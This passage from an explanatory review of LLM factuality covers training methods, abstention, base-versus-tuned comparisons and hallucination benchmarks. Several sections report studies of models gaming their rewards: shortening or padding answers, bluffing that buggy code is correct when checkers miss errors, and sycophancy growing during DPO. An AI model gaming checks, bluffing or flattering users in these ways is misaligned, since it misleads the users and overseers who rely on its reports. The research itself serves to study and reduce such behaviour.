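Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6), so wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5. The model declined to answer 55% of PopQA's short questions about obscure facts, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When told to answer every question, it got as many right as before, so the training had not erased its factual knowledge.

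The penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the model from learning to decline everything, even though "I don't know" earns the same reward as a right answer. By the formula given earlier for the optimal model under RLHF, training removes nearly all the wrong answers, while right answers and declining keep their original ratio. Suppose the original model answers one question correctly 90% of the time and declines 0.1% of the time. After training, it would almost always answer. If it answers another correctly 0.1% of the time and declines 1% of the time, it would decline about 91% of the time. Real training only approximates the formula, but the formula explains how giving right answers and declining the same reward can produce sensible caution.

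### How models game the score

The simplest way to avoid false claims is to make fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims is free of errors 77% of the time, and one with twenty claims only 36%. A reward given only to error-free answers therefore favours short ones. In one experiment by Chen, Asai and colleagues, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was too low, and tripling the penalty fixed this.

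The reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues discourages short answers even without its detail term. Because of the added 1 in S/(T+1), an answer with three true claims out of three earns 0.75, while one with eighteen out of twenty earns 0.86. For DPO, both teams chose pairs of similar length so that the model couldn't learn simply to prefer the shorter answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses a penalty for excessive length, along with a reward for general quality. Whether a developer needs to discourage short answers or long ones depends on which the rest of the reward favors.

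Rewarding detail encourages padding. When asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version of the Meta model said he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The preference term reduces padding, but only as far as the judge can recognise it. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained the method and found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the accuracy score of every method they tested that gave long answers, by 4 to 15 points.

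Models can also exploit what a checker fails to detect. Binary RAR gives full reward to any statement that the retrieved pages don't contradict, so an invented detail about an obscure person can earn as much as a true one. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied this kind of gap in *Honesty Is a Race*. They asked small models whether programs contained bugs. Calling a faulty program correct paid b every time, as if the tests had missed the bug. Calling it buggy paid r, but only if the model also supplied an input on which the program failed, which it managed with probability p. Bluffing therefore pays better when

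$$b > p\,r$$

In runs on code, logic problems and school mathematics, honesty never collapsed when pr was greater than b. When pr was well below b, the models came to bluff almost every time. Simply raising the reward for finding bugs did not solve the problem, because with pr at three times b, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A developer who rewards factual claims seldom knows how often the checker misses an error, so finding a safe balance would be harder than in these experiments.

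### Whether the gains hold up

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five factuality methods, including FLAME and the Meta method, but could not fully reproduce any of them. They reproduced FLAME's gain in accuracy but not its claim to preserve helpfulness. Its answers won 37.7% of comparisons with ordinary SFT and DPO, while the published figure was 51.2%. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each of the five methods and tested the resulting models on the same four sets of questions. Apart from two results on long answers, no method improved significantly on the original model. One method designed for short questions made the model answer long-form prompts with a single word.

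They could run only a tenth of the published training for the Meta method. The share of claims that were supported rose by one to three percentage points, but the number of supported claims fell. This leaves the original result without independent confirmation but doesn't refute it. Tian and colleagues' method, F-DPO and Binary RAR were not among the five. The choice of evidence, judge and formula also changed the scores more than any training method did, so small differences between published scores are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

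### When training checks only the final answer

Reinforcement learning on mathematics has a more reliable checker, but it usually tests only the final answer. Suppose a model calculates 12 × 15 by writing that 12 × 10 is 130 and 12 × 5 is 50, then adding them to get 180. Both steps are false, but the errors cancel out to give the right answer, so training makes the whole attempt more likely, including the false steps. If another attempt gets both steps right but adds them wrongly, training makes its true statements less likely. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *FaithRL* that leaving the steps unsupervised encourages overconfidence and unsound reasoning.

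The problem is worse when there are few possible answers, because bad reasoning often reaches the right one by luck. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained models to judge whether posts broke the company's rules. When they rewarded only the correct verdict, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Measured factual errors fell, largely because the model made fewer statements that could be wrong. Models that had first learned from demonstrations kept their well-organised explanations, but more of the content was false.

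Training on mathematics also gives a model little practice with facts about the world, and the reward does nothing to discourage false claims about people or places because such claims hardly come up. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suggest that this is why two reasoning models had lower supported shares on long factual answers than their non-reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 had a supported share of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ 32B had 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. GPT-4o preferred the reasoning models' answers in both cases.

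### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Short questions give a different picture. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, and sorted them by how developers had trained them. These are some of the results:

| Training for reasoning | Model | SimpleQA: before → after | TriviaQA: before → after |
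|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | Qwen 3 32B | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo 7B RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen 32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| SFT on a stronger model's reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
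| SFT on a stronger model's reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models trained with both stages improved on both tests, while those trained with only one mostly got worse. Yao and colleagues found that the one-stage models tended to repeat the same faulty reasoning, and that those trained only with reinforcement learning sometimes gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. Such failures can lower accuracy even if the facts are still in the parameters. The one-stage models' confidence had also become a poorer guide to their accuracy.

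The models come from different developers and differ in much more than the training recipe, so the study can't show that the missing stage caused the decline. It also counts only right answers, without separating false answers from refusals to answer.

DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3 on these short questions but worse on the long answers that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested. These results are compatible because reasoning can help a model recall a stored fact, as the earlier research on failed recall also found, without stopping it from adding false details when it writes at length.

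OpenAI's models fit the finding about recipes less well. Yao and colleagues note that OpenAI observed more hallucination in o3 than in o1, an earlier and less capable reasoning model. The January 2026 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but continuing disagreement about those with full post-training.

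At least one later reasoning model is an exception to this pattern. In the SimpleQA comparison described earlier, GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini, mainly because it declined to answer far more questions.

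## Comparing a tuned model with its own base model

The design of the test often determines whether a tuned model or its base model scores higher, because a test that suits one can hide the other's knowledge. This makes it harder to tell from the comparison what tuning changed, even though the tuned model starts with the base model's parameters.

### What a fair comparison needs

Prompt format matters most for the base model. In the URIAL experiment described earlier, GPT-4 rated the base Llama 2 70B well below its tuned version when the base model was given a plain template, but slightly above it when the base model was given a better prompt. Researchers should choose a good prompt for each model, using questions they leave out of the final score. They should also run both models on the same prompt to see how much of any gap comes from the prompts.

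Worked examples in the prompt can help or hurt. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) gives scores for six base models on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. These are four of them:

| Base model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, examples | MedCalc, no examples | MedCalc, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 56.7 | 73.9 | 62.1 | 46.4 |
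| SmolLM 3B | 86.5 | 93.3 | 61.9 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 97.7 | 93.0 | 52.1 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 95.4 | 51.7 | 61.6 |

The paper concludes that examples improve base models, but scores fell in 5 of the 12 comparisons. With examples, Llama 3B's score rose 17 points on one test and fell 16 on the other. Differences that large could easily change whether a base model beats its tuned version. With one worked example on MedCalc, every base model except Qwen 3 0.6B beat its tuned version.

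The number of answers drawn from each model matters because tuning often makes a model's answers less varied. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, compared the base Qwen 3 4B with its tuned version on two sets of questions about facts, many of them obscure. They used beam search, which looks for the most probable answers instead of drawing answers at random, and kept 50 per question:

| Questions and model | Accuracy | Right answer among the 50 | Probability of the right answer, when found |
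|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, base | 13.1% | 31.6% | 12.4% |
| PopQA, tuned | 10.7% | 24.1% | 32.3% |
| Wikidata, base | 20.7% | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| Wikidata, tuned | 18.1% | 55.2% | 20.8% |

The base model is more accurate on both sets. On PopQA, however, a single random draw would be right about 4% of the time for the base model and 8% for the tuned one, estimated roughly by multiplying the last two columns. The base model does better when a test takes each model's most likely answer, but the tuned model would probably do better if the test drew one answer at random.

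The treatment of abstentions can also reverse a result. In the biography test by Becker and colleagues, Alibaba's official tuned version of Qwen 3 4B declined 243 of the 500 subjects, while the version with ordinary SFT on Open Assistant declined 4. The published FActScores count a refusal as fully correct, but the same results also allow other ways of counting:

| How a refusal counts | Official version | Open Assistant version |
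|---|---|---|
| Fully correct (as published) | 79.3 | 34.1 |
| Left out | about 60 | about 34 |
| Worth nothing | about 31 | about 33 |

The official version looks more than twice as good on the first count and slightly worse on the last. No single count suits every purpose, so a comparison should report right, wrong and declined answers separately. A comparison with a base model also needs a fourth category for output that is not an answer at all.

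### The instruction tax

The strongest recent evidence that tuning can damage factual recall comes from *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, in which Christophe Khalil and Aya Mourad describe their entry in a 2026 contest. Models had to list every correct answer to a factual query, such as the countries that border a given country. Contestants could use models of up to 32 billion parameters but could not fine-tune them or give them documents.

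To choose a model, Khalil and Mourad first ran a quick test on the areas of 100 places. They asked for each area in several wordings, drew 8 to 12 answers, and took the most common one. An answer within 5% of the true figure counted as right. They gave the base models an unfinished sentence to complete, and tried the tuned models both in chat and with the same sentence. They also recorded a "ceiling", the share of places for which the right answer appeared at least once.

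| Model | Base | Tuned, chat | Tuned, same prompt as base | Ceiling: base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 → 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 → 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 → 0.87 |

The tuned Gemma 3 models scored slightly lower with the base model's prompt than in chat, so the chat format can't explain their low scores. The drop from base to tuned model was much smaller for Gemma 2 27B and Mistral-Nemo, at 0.08 in chat.

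The contest entry used the base Gemma 3 27B. Each prompt contained 4 to 12 completed examples followed by an unfinished one. The system drew 64 to 256 answers per query and kept those that recurred often enough. It scored 0.684 on the official test of 475 queries. The team's best system for the tuned version used chat and scored 0.568, even though it also had worked examples, varied hints on approaching each query, and a separate yes-or-no check of each candidate answer. The base model was ahead on all six types of fact, by 0.20 on areas but only 0.01 on land borders.

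Part of this 0.116 gap comes from differences in how the two systems prompted the models and selected answers, rather than from tuning. When Khalil and Mourad ran the tuned Gemma 3 27B in the base model's system, it scored about 0.60, which was 0.085 below the base model but better than it did in the chat system built for it. The drop was also 0.085 for Gemma 3 12B, but only 0.016 for Mistral-Nemo and zero for Gemma 2 27B.

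The number of answers drawn mattered here too. The base system scored 0.622 with 8 answers per query and 0.660 with 64, though one of the prompts also changed between the two results. A user who asks a question once doesn't get the benefit of drawing many answers.

Nearly a fifth of the contest's queries had no answer, such as the city where a living person died. Returning nothing earned full marks on these queries and no marks on the others. The scoring therefore rewarded a model for recognising that no answer exists, but treated "I don't know" about a real fact like a false answer. The base system did well on the queries without answers partly because of how Khalil and Mourad built it. About a third of the examples in its prompts for questions with lists of answers had "none" as the answer. They also set its thresholds using the training questions and added a check on whether a person was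 still alive. The system's good abstention is therefore weak evidence of what base models do unaided.

### Did the tuned model forget?

Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 27B "forgot facts it learned". Their results strongly support the claim that its answers got worse. With the same prompt, the gap between the tuned and base models was 0.30. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two such scores is about 0.12 if the scores are treated as independent. The gaps of 0.08 for the other two models are within that margin.

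Their choice of wording adds some uncertainty to the scores. For each model, they reported only the best result among the wordings they tried, using the same 100 questions to pick the wording and to score the model. This raises every score a little, and most for a model whose results vary a lot between wordings. They acknowledge this and recommend using the scores only to rank models. Picking the best wording is unlikely to have produced a gap of 0.30.

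The lower ceiling is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks. If a model gives the right answer with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random draws is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With ten draws, an answer with a probability of 20% appears at least once 89% of the time, while an answer with a probability of 2% appears only 18% of the time. With 64 draws, the 2% answer would appear 73% of the time. A small sample can therefore miss a fact that the model can still produce, and tuning that only concentrated probability on the most likely answer would lower the share of questions with at least one correct draw.

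But narrower sampling can't easily explain why the most common answer became wrong. If tuning had only made the model more certain of its existing first choice, the score based on the most common answer would have stayed about the same. For the Gemma 3 models it fell by about a third or more, so tuning changed which answer came first. The Qwen results also suggest a change in ranking, though a smaller one. Beam search selects answers by rank, so sharpening the probabilities alone should have left most right answers among the top 50, but fewer of them were there after tuning.

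A change in rank doesn't prove that the fact has gone, because tuning may have made it harder to retrieve or made round numbers and other typical-looking answers more likely. A right answer among 50 also doesn't prove that the base model knew the fact, because a model can sometimes guess the answer from the question. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the question was what Yungay is the capital of, and "Yungay Province" came 29th, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³.

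Researchers could test better for forgetting by drawing thousands of answers, letting the tuned model reason before it answers, or training it briefly on unrelated questions, and then checking whether the missing facts return. If they return, the tuning hid them rather than erased them. Until someone runs such tests on Gemma 3, it is safer to conclude that its tuning made exact figures harder to recall, not that it erased them.

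### A benchmark on which tuned models kept up

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, found no such loss. They tested models on how common things are among different groups of Americans, such as what share of people of a certain age and income have diabetes. They gave each model a question with lettered answers and used its probabilities for the letters as its estimate, so a 25% probability on the letter for "yes" counted as an estimate of 25%. They compared these estimates with data from large surveys.

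On 94 tasks of this kind, the tuned version scored at least as well as the base model in all five pairs tested, including Gemma 3 27B. That makes it hard to argue that tuning broadly damaged Gemma 3's knowledge.

The benchmark is a weak counterexample, though. The best model averaged only 17 points out of 100 with this method, where 0 means no better than a simple guess. Scores can't go below zero, so a task that started at zero could improve with tuning, as a number of them did, but couldn't appear to get worse. The lettered format probably also suits tuned models, which have had more practice with such questions. In their main text, Plečko and colleagues claim only that tuning makes no substantial difference.

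Both findings could be right. A model must recall the area of a particular lake as a single figure, while it can draw on much related text to estimate roughly how many older people have diabetes. Tuning might impair that kind of recall without affecting such estimates. But scores this low are poor evidence that there was much knowledge to preserve.

### Scores after each stage

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't show which stage of training caused a change. Open projects help by releasing checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Checkpoints from SFT onward can all answer in the same chat format, so comparing them avoids much of the trouble with prompts.

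The scores for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, given at the start, show why this is useful. Its recall of facts improved with DPO, then fell below its pre-DPO level with reinforcement learning. Someone who saw only the first and last scores might have blamed DPO for a loss that occurred during reinforcement learning.

DPO, the stage that improved recall, also made Olmo 3 7B more sycophantic. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Much of the DPO data consisted of two sets of 125,000 pairs. In one set, the preferred answer came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. In the other, a GPT model judged the answers. Training on the second set alone produced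 less sycophancy than training on the first alone, so the increase depends on how developers build the pairs as well as on DPO itself.

Olmo's Instruct model starts from the Think model rather than directly from the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the Think model had already trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The difference between the base model and Instruct after SFT therefore reflects two rounds of SFT, the first for a different purpose. The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO, so comparing them with the base model shows the effect of reinforcement learning more clearly. That effect may differ in a model that has already gone through SFT and DPO.

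An experiment by Becker and colleagues gives some idea of what the first stage of Tülu 3 teaches. They trained the base Qwen 3 4B only on Tülu 3's SFT data. The resulting model declined only one of the 500 biographies, and 34.4% of its claims were supported. Training on the much smaller Open Assistant dataset gave 36.0%. The official Qwen version, which went through Alibaba's full post-training, reached 60.5% and made more supported claims in total, despite declining almost half the subjects. Using much more SFT data did not by itself make the model more factual or more willing to decline, but some part of Alibaba's training evidently did.

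### Fewer non-answers, more wrong answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published the best-known argument that tuning makes models less dependable. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They used 15 prompt wordings for each type of task and classified every response as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

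Larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers and were less sensitive to the wording. But they also gave more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 hardly avoided any. The researchers call this tendency ultracrepidarianism, meaning giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about, and measure it as the share of failures that are wrong answers:

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{avoidant}}$$

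To separate the effect of tuning from that of size, one study compared nine LLaMA and BLOOM base models with their tuned versions. The tuned versions gave more incorrect answers and clearly avoided fewer questions. The tuned BLOOM models were instruction-tuned without human ratings, so ratings can't be the only cause of these changes.

Avoidance also rose little on questions people find harder, where it would have been most useful. No LLaMA model answered even 60% of the easiest questions correctly. In a separate study, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, including on difficult questions.

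The main weakness of the comparison is what counts as avoidance. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues include output that can't be interpreted as an answer, and report that base models tended to produce this kind. A hypothetical example with 100 questions shows how much it can matter:

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 45 |
| Wrong | 40 | 50 |
| Declined | 5 | 5 |
| Output that is not an answer | 25 | 0 |
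| Wrong as a share of all failures | 57% | 91% |
| The same, ignoring output that is not an answer | 89% | 91% |

Here the tuned model has stopped producing rambling text, and wrong answers have replaced some of it. The model is no worse at admitting ignorance. Tuned models more often avoided a question by saying that they didn't know, which the researchers call a positive trend, but the increase was inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall drop.

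Their practical point partly holds despite this objection. People act on plausible wrong answers but not on a page of irrelevant text. A user who can't check the answers is therefore worse off when tuning replaces obvious failures with hidden ones, even if the base model never detected that it lacked an answer.

Other researchers raised further objections in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Andreas Kaltenbrunner pointed out that anagrams, long additions and questions about distances between cities are especially hard for language models, and that few people use the models for these tasks. Josep Curto noted that the participants were not experts. Pablo Haya objected that the models dated from 2023 and that the study left out OpenAI's o1. He expected the conclusions to hold for GPT-4o and Llama 3, which used a similar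 approach to their predecessors. But when he tried the paper's example questions on o1-preview, it did much better than GPT-4 had.

### Whether newer models still avoid too little

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues responded to the point about newer models by collecting dozens of examples in which o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B still made the same kinds of mistake, including answering questions beyond their ability. These examples, which they describe as anecdotal, show that the problem persisted in late 2024, but not how common it was.

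Models released since then differ in how often they decline to answer. The official Qwen 3 4B declined almost half of the biographies and 85 of the 500 subjects on WildHalu. In the SimpleQA tests described earlier, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 often declined, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro seldom did. Some leading models therefore still show the pattern that Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found, but it is not an inevitable result of size or tuning. These results come from finished assistants tested without their base models, so they can't show whether tuning added the caution or preserved it. The experiments with Qwen 3 4B suggest that tuning added it, since the same base model declined almost nothing after SFT on ordinary demonstrations.

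## How often finished assistants are wrong now

Published error rates for GPT-5 and its variants range from about 1% to more than 90%, depending on the questions, what counts as an error, and whether the model can search the web.

### Checking the sources in a conversation

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on long answers with citations, using 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After the assistant answers an opening question, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

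On the first three subjects, an automatic judge takes up to five claims from each answer and checks whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. The judge searches the web and can read whole documents. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, an assistant cited the paper on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, to support the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but it describes a test whose answers should not change over time.

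Programming answers are judged whole. A single invented package, import or function call makes the entire answer a hallucination.

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
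| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average hallucination rate of the 17 set-ups tested. Without search, its rate was 60.0%, but this counts true claims attributed to the wrong paper as hallucinations, so it isn't the share of claims that were false. A model without search also has to cite from memory. The questions are deliberately hard, and half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations.

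Search eliminated most of the invented sources. On research questions, the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. But the cited sources still did not support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Claude's. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and that GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often while Claude relied more on encyclopedias. Claude's lead may therefore come partly from citing pages it could read.

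These citation failures are harder for a reader to catch than an invented paper, because the link works and the title looks right.

The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked about 120 of the same claims, and the judge agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether the source was right and 87.9% on whether the source supported the claim. Gaps of a few points between models are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

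Errors also built up during conversations about the three cited subjects. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in later answers, which fits nostalgebraist's argument that a model treats its own earlier guesses as evidence. In programming, the error rate fell from turn to turn, probably because the follow-up questions narrowed to a particular function or bug.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

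Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a widely quoted "hallucination rate" that is easy to misread. It comes from a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The test's main result is a net score from −100 to 100, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer does not lower the score. Artificial Analysis (2025) chose this scoring to discourage guessing.

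The company's page for the original version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, defines the hallucination rate as

$$h = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so it leaves out right answers. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues used almost the same measure to support their claim that tuned models avoid too few questions.

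GPT-5.5 shows how far this can be from an ordinary error rate. At its highest reasoning setting, it got 57% of the questions right, the best accuracy on Artificial Analysis' page in April 2026. The newsletter writer Zieminski gives its hallucination rate as 86%. If a is the accuracy, the share of all questions answered wrongly is

$$w = h(1-a) = 0.86 \times 0.43 \approx 0.37$$

GPT-5.5 therefore got about 37% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 6%. Its net score was about 20.

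GPT-5.5 got 57 of every hundred questions right and gave wrong answers to 86% of the other 43, or about 37. That is about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one, which is still a lot, but less than half the 1.51 confident wrong answers that the website Live in the Future reported. The website divided 86 by 57, but the 86% is a share of only the questions the model didn't get right, while the 57% is a share of all the questions.

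The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, answers 25 wrongly and declines 25. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it answered wrongly on 25 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to the 25 questions it declined, its rate rises to 100%, even though it still answers only the same 25 wrongly.

A low rate can be just as misleading. In the September 2026 version of the leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. It almost never gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, but that doesn't mean it could answer many questions.

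### Gemini 4 and the other recent models

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis updated its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark to v1.1, removing questions that had become too easy for the leading models. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon came second with 11% and had the best net score, 54. Both results are for the models' "high" setting.

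The published accuracy, hallucination rate and net score are linked, so any two of them give the rest. In this table, the shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published figures, as are Carbon's accuracy, Fable's hallucination rate and GPT-5.5's net score. All are rounded:

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
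| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the new version, but it gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, Carbon scores higher when c is above about 0.54. Someone who can easily check the answers might still prefer Fable.

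Argon's error rate was 4%, even lower than Carbon's 11%, largely because it left many questions unanswered. Its net score was below 46, the lowest of the top three scores, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right.

Progress over the previous year was still large. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that only four of 40 models scored above zero, led by Gemini 3 Pro at 13. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the original version with 44. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) had upgraded the models that grade answers for its main index, which it said raised scores slightly. Small changes across that date are therefore unreliable, but the upgrade can't easily explain a gain of 31 points.

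Developers might also have trained their models on the questions that Artificial Analysis made public. If they had, the models should do better on the public questions than on the private ones. Across 86 models, the average net score was slightly higher on the private questions, by 0.2 points.

### Questions that ordinary people ask

Experts write hard questions to separate the best models, so the resulting error rates are a poor guide to everyday use. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact instead put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in the summer of 2026. The subjects ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's staff assessed the answers for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes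 balance on political questions.

Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive questions. Most errors were of other kinds, such as giving old figures as current or describing rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes an accuracy test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. On 15 September, DeepSeek said that Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Asked when England last won a major football tournament, several models gave the right year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had changed to £9.95 in June 2025.

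Another error came when Gemini was asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026. It subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and got 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the total included arrivals on 1 August itself, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have missed the error.

Twenty-two questions are too few to give an error rate for chatbots in general. Repeating them daily is more informative, because it exposes faults that a single test would probably miss. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one day in ten, a test on one day has a 90% chance of missing the error.

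Full Fact ran a separate trial on false claims spreading online. Starting in February 2026, reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about each claim shortly before publishing an article on it, then again afterwards. Full Fact counted 39 major errors in five months, many about fake or mislabelled images. Most of the models described an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window as real. Some gave correct answers after the article came out, often citing it, but others repeated the mistake. The count is a warning about breaking news, where there may be no reliable page to find yet, but it doesn't give the proportion of answers that were wrong.

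In a larger test from 2026, the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, compared language models' answers to more than 22,000 prompts about public services with official government sources. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, many answers were correct, but the models rarely responded that they didn't know something. Llama 3.1 8B incorrectly answered that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. The models tested were mostly small or old, so these results are weaker evidence about the best assistants.

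Forum AI, a start-up, put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The figure for Grok was almost 52%. An answer with one error among ten claims counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. For example, if each answer made ten claims and each claim independently had a 4.4% chance of being wrong, about 36% of answers would contain an error. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which makes these figures less certain.

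Forum AI reported a much higher headline figure, with 90% of election answers failing on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Only 36% of the answers contained a factual error, so most of the failures were not factual errors.

### What developers claim

Developers usually report relative improvements. OpenAI, for example, claimed a 52.5% reduction in hallucinations for GPT-5.5 Instant. That cut would take an error rate of 40% down to 19%, or a rate of 2% down to just under 1%. Users would notice the first improvement much more than the second. The percentage also doesn't show whether the model learned to give more right answers, decline more often, or write shorter answers with fewer claims.

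The choice of test matters even more than the choice of baseline, as the results for GPT-5 show:

| Test and version of GPT-5 | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, GPT-5 family without search | False claim on a well-documented subject | about 1% |
| SimpleQA, with reasoning and search | Short answer that is not right | 4.9% |
| SimpleQA, without search | Short answer that is wrong | 44% |
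| HalluHard legal questions, no reasoning or search | Claim its cited source does not support | 52.8% |
| HalluHard research questions, no reasoning or search | Claim its cited source does not support | 91.1% |

The LongFact figure comes from OpenAI, and Fan and colleagues cite it as a sign that the test has become too easy. They say the same about SimpleQA with search, because an estimated 3% of its reference answers are wrong, so no model can score much above 97% except by luck. The 44% comes from the open-rubric experiment by Kalai and colleagues.

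All five figures can be right, so a company can quote the first to show how reliable its model is, while a critic can quote the last.

### Separating tuning from everything else

The effect of search is the easiest to measure, because researchers can switch it on and off for the same model. In HalluHard, search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut GPT-5.2's by 29%. But Claude's programming answers and GPT-5.2's legal answers got slightly worse with search.

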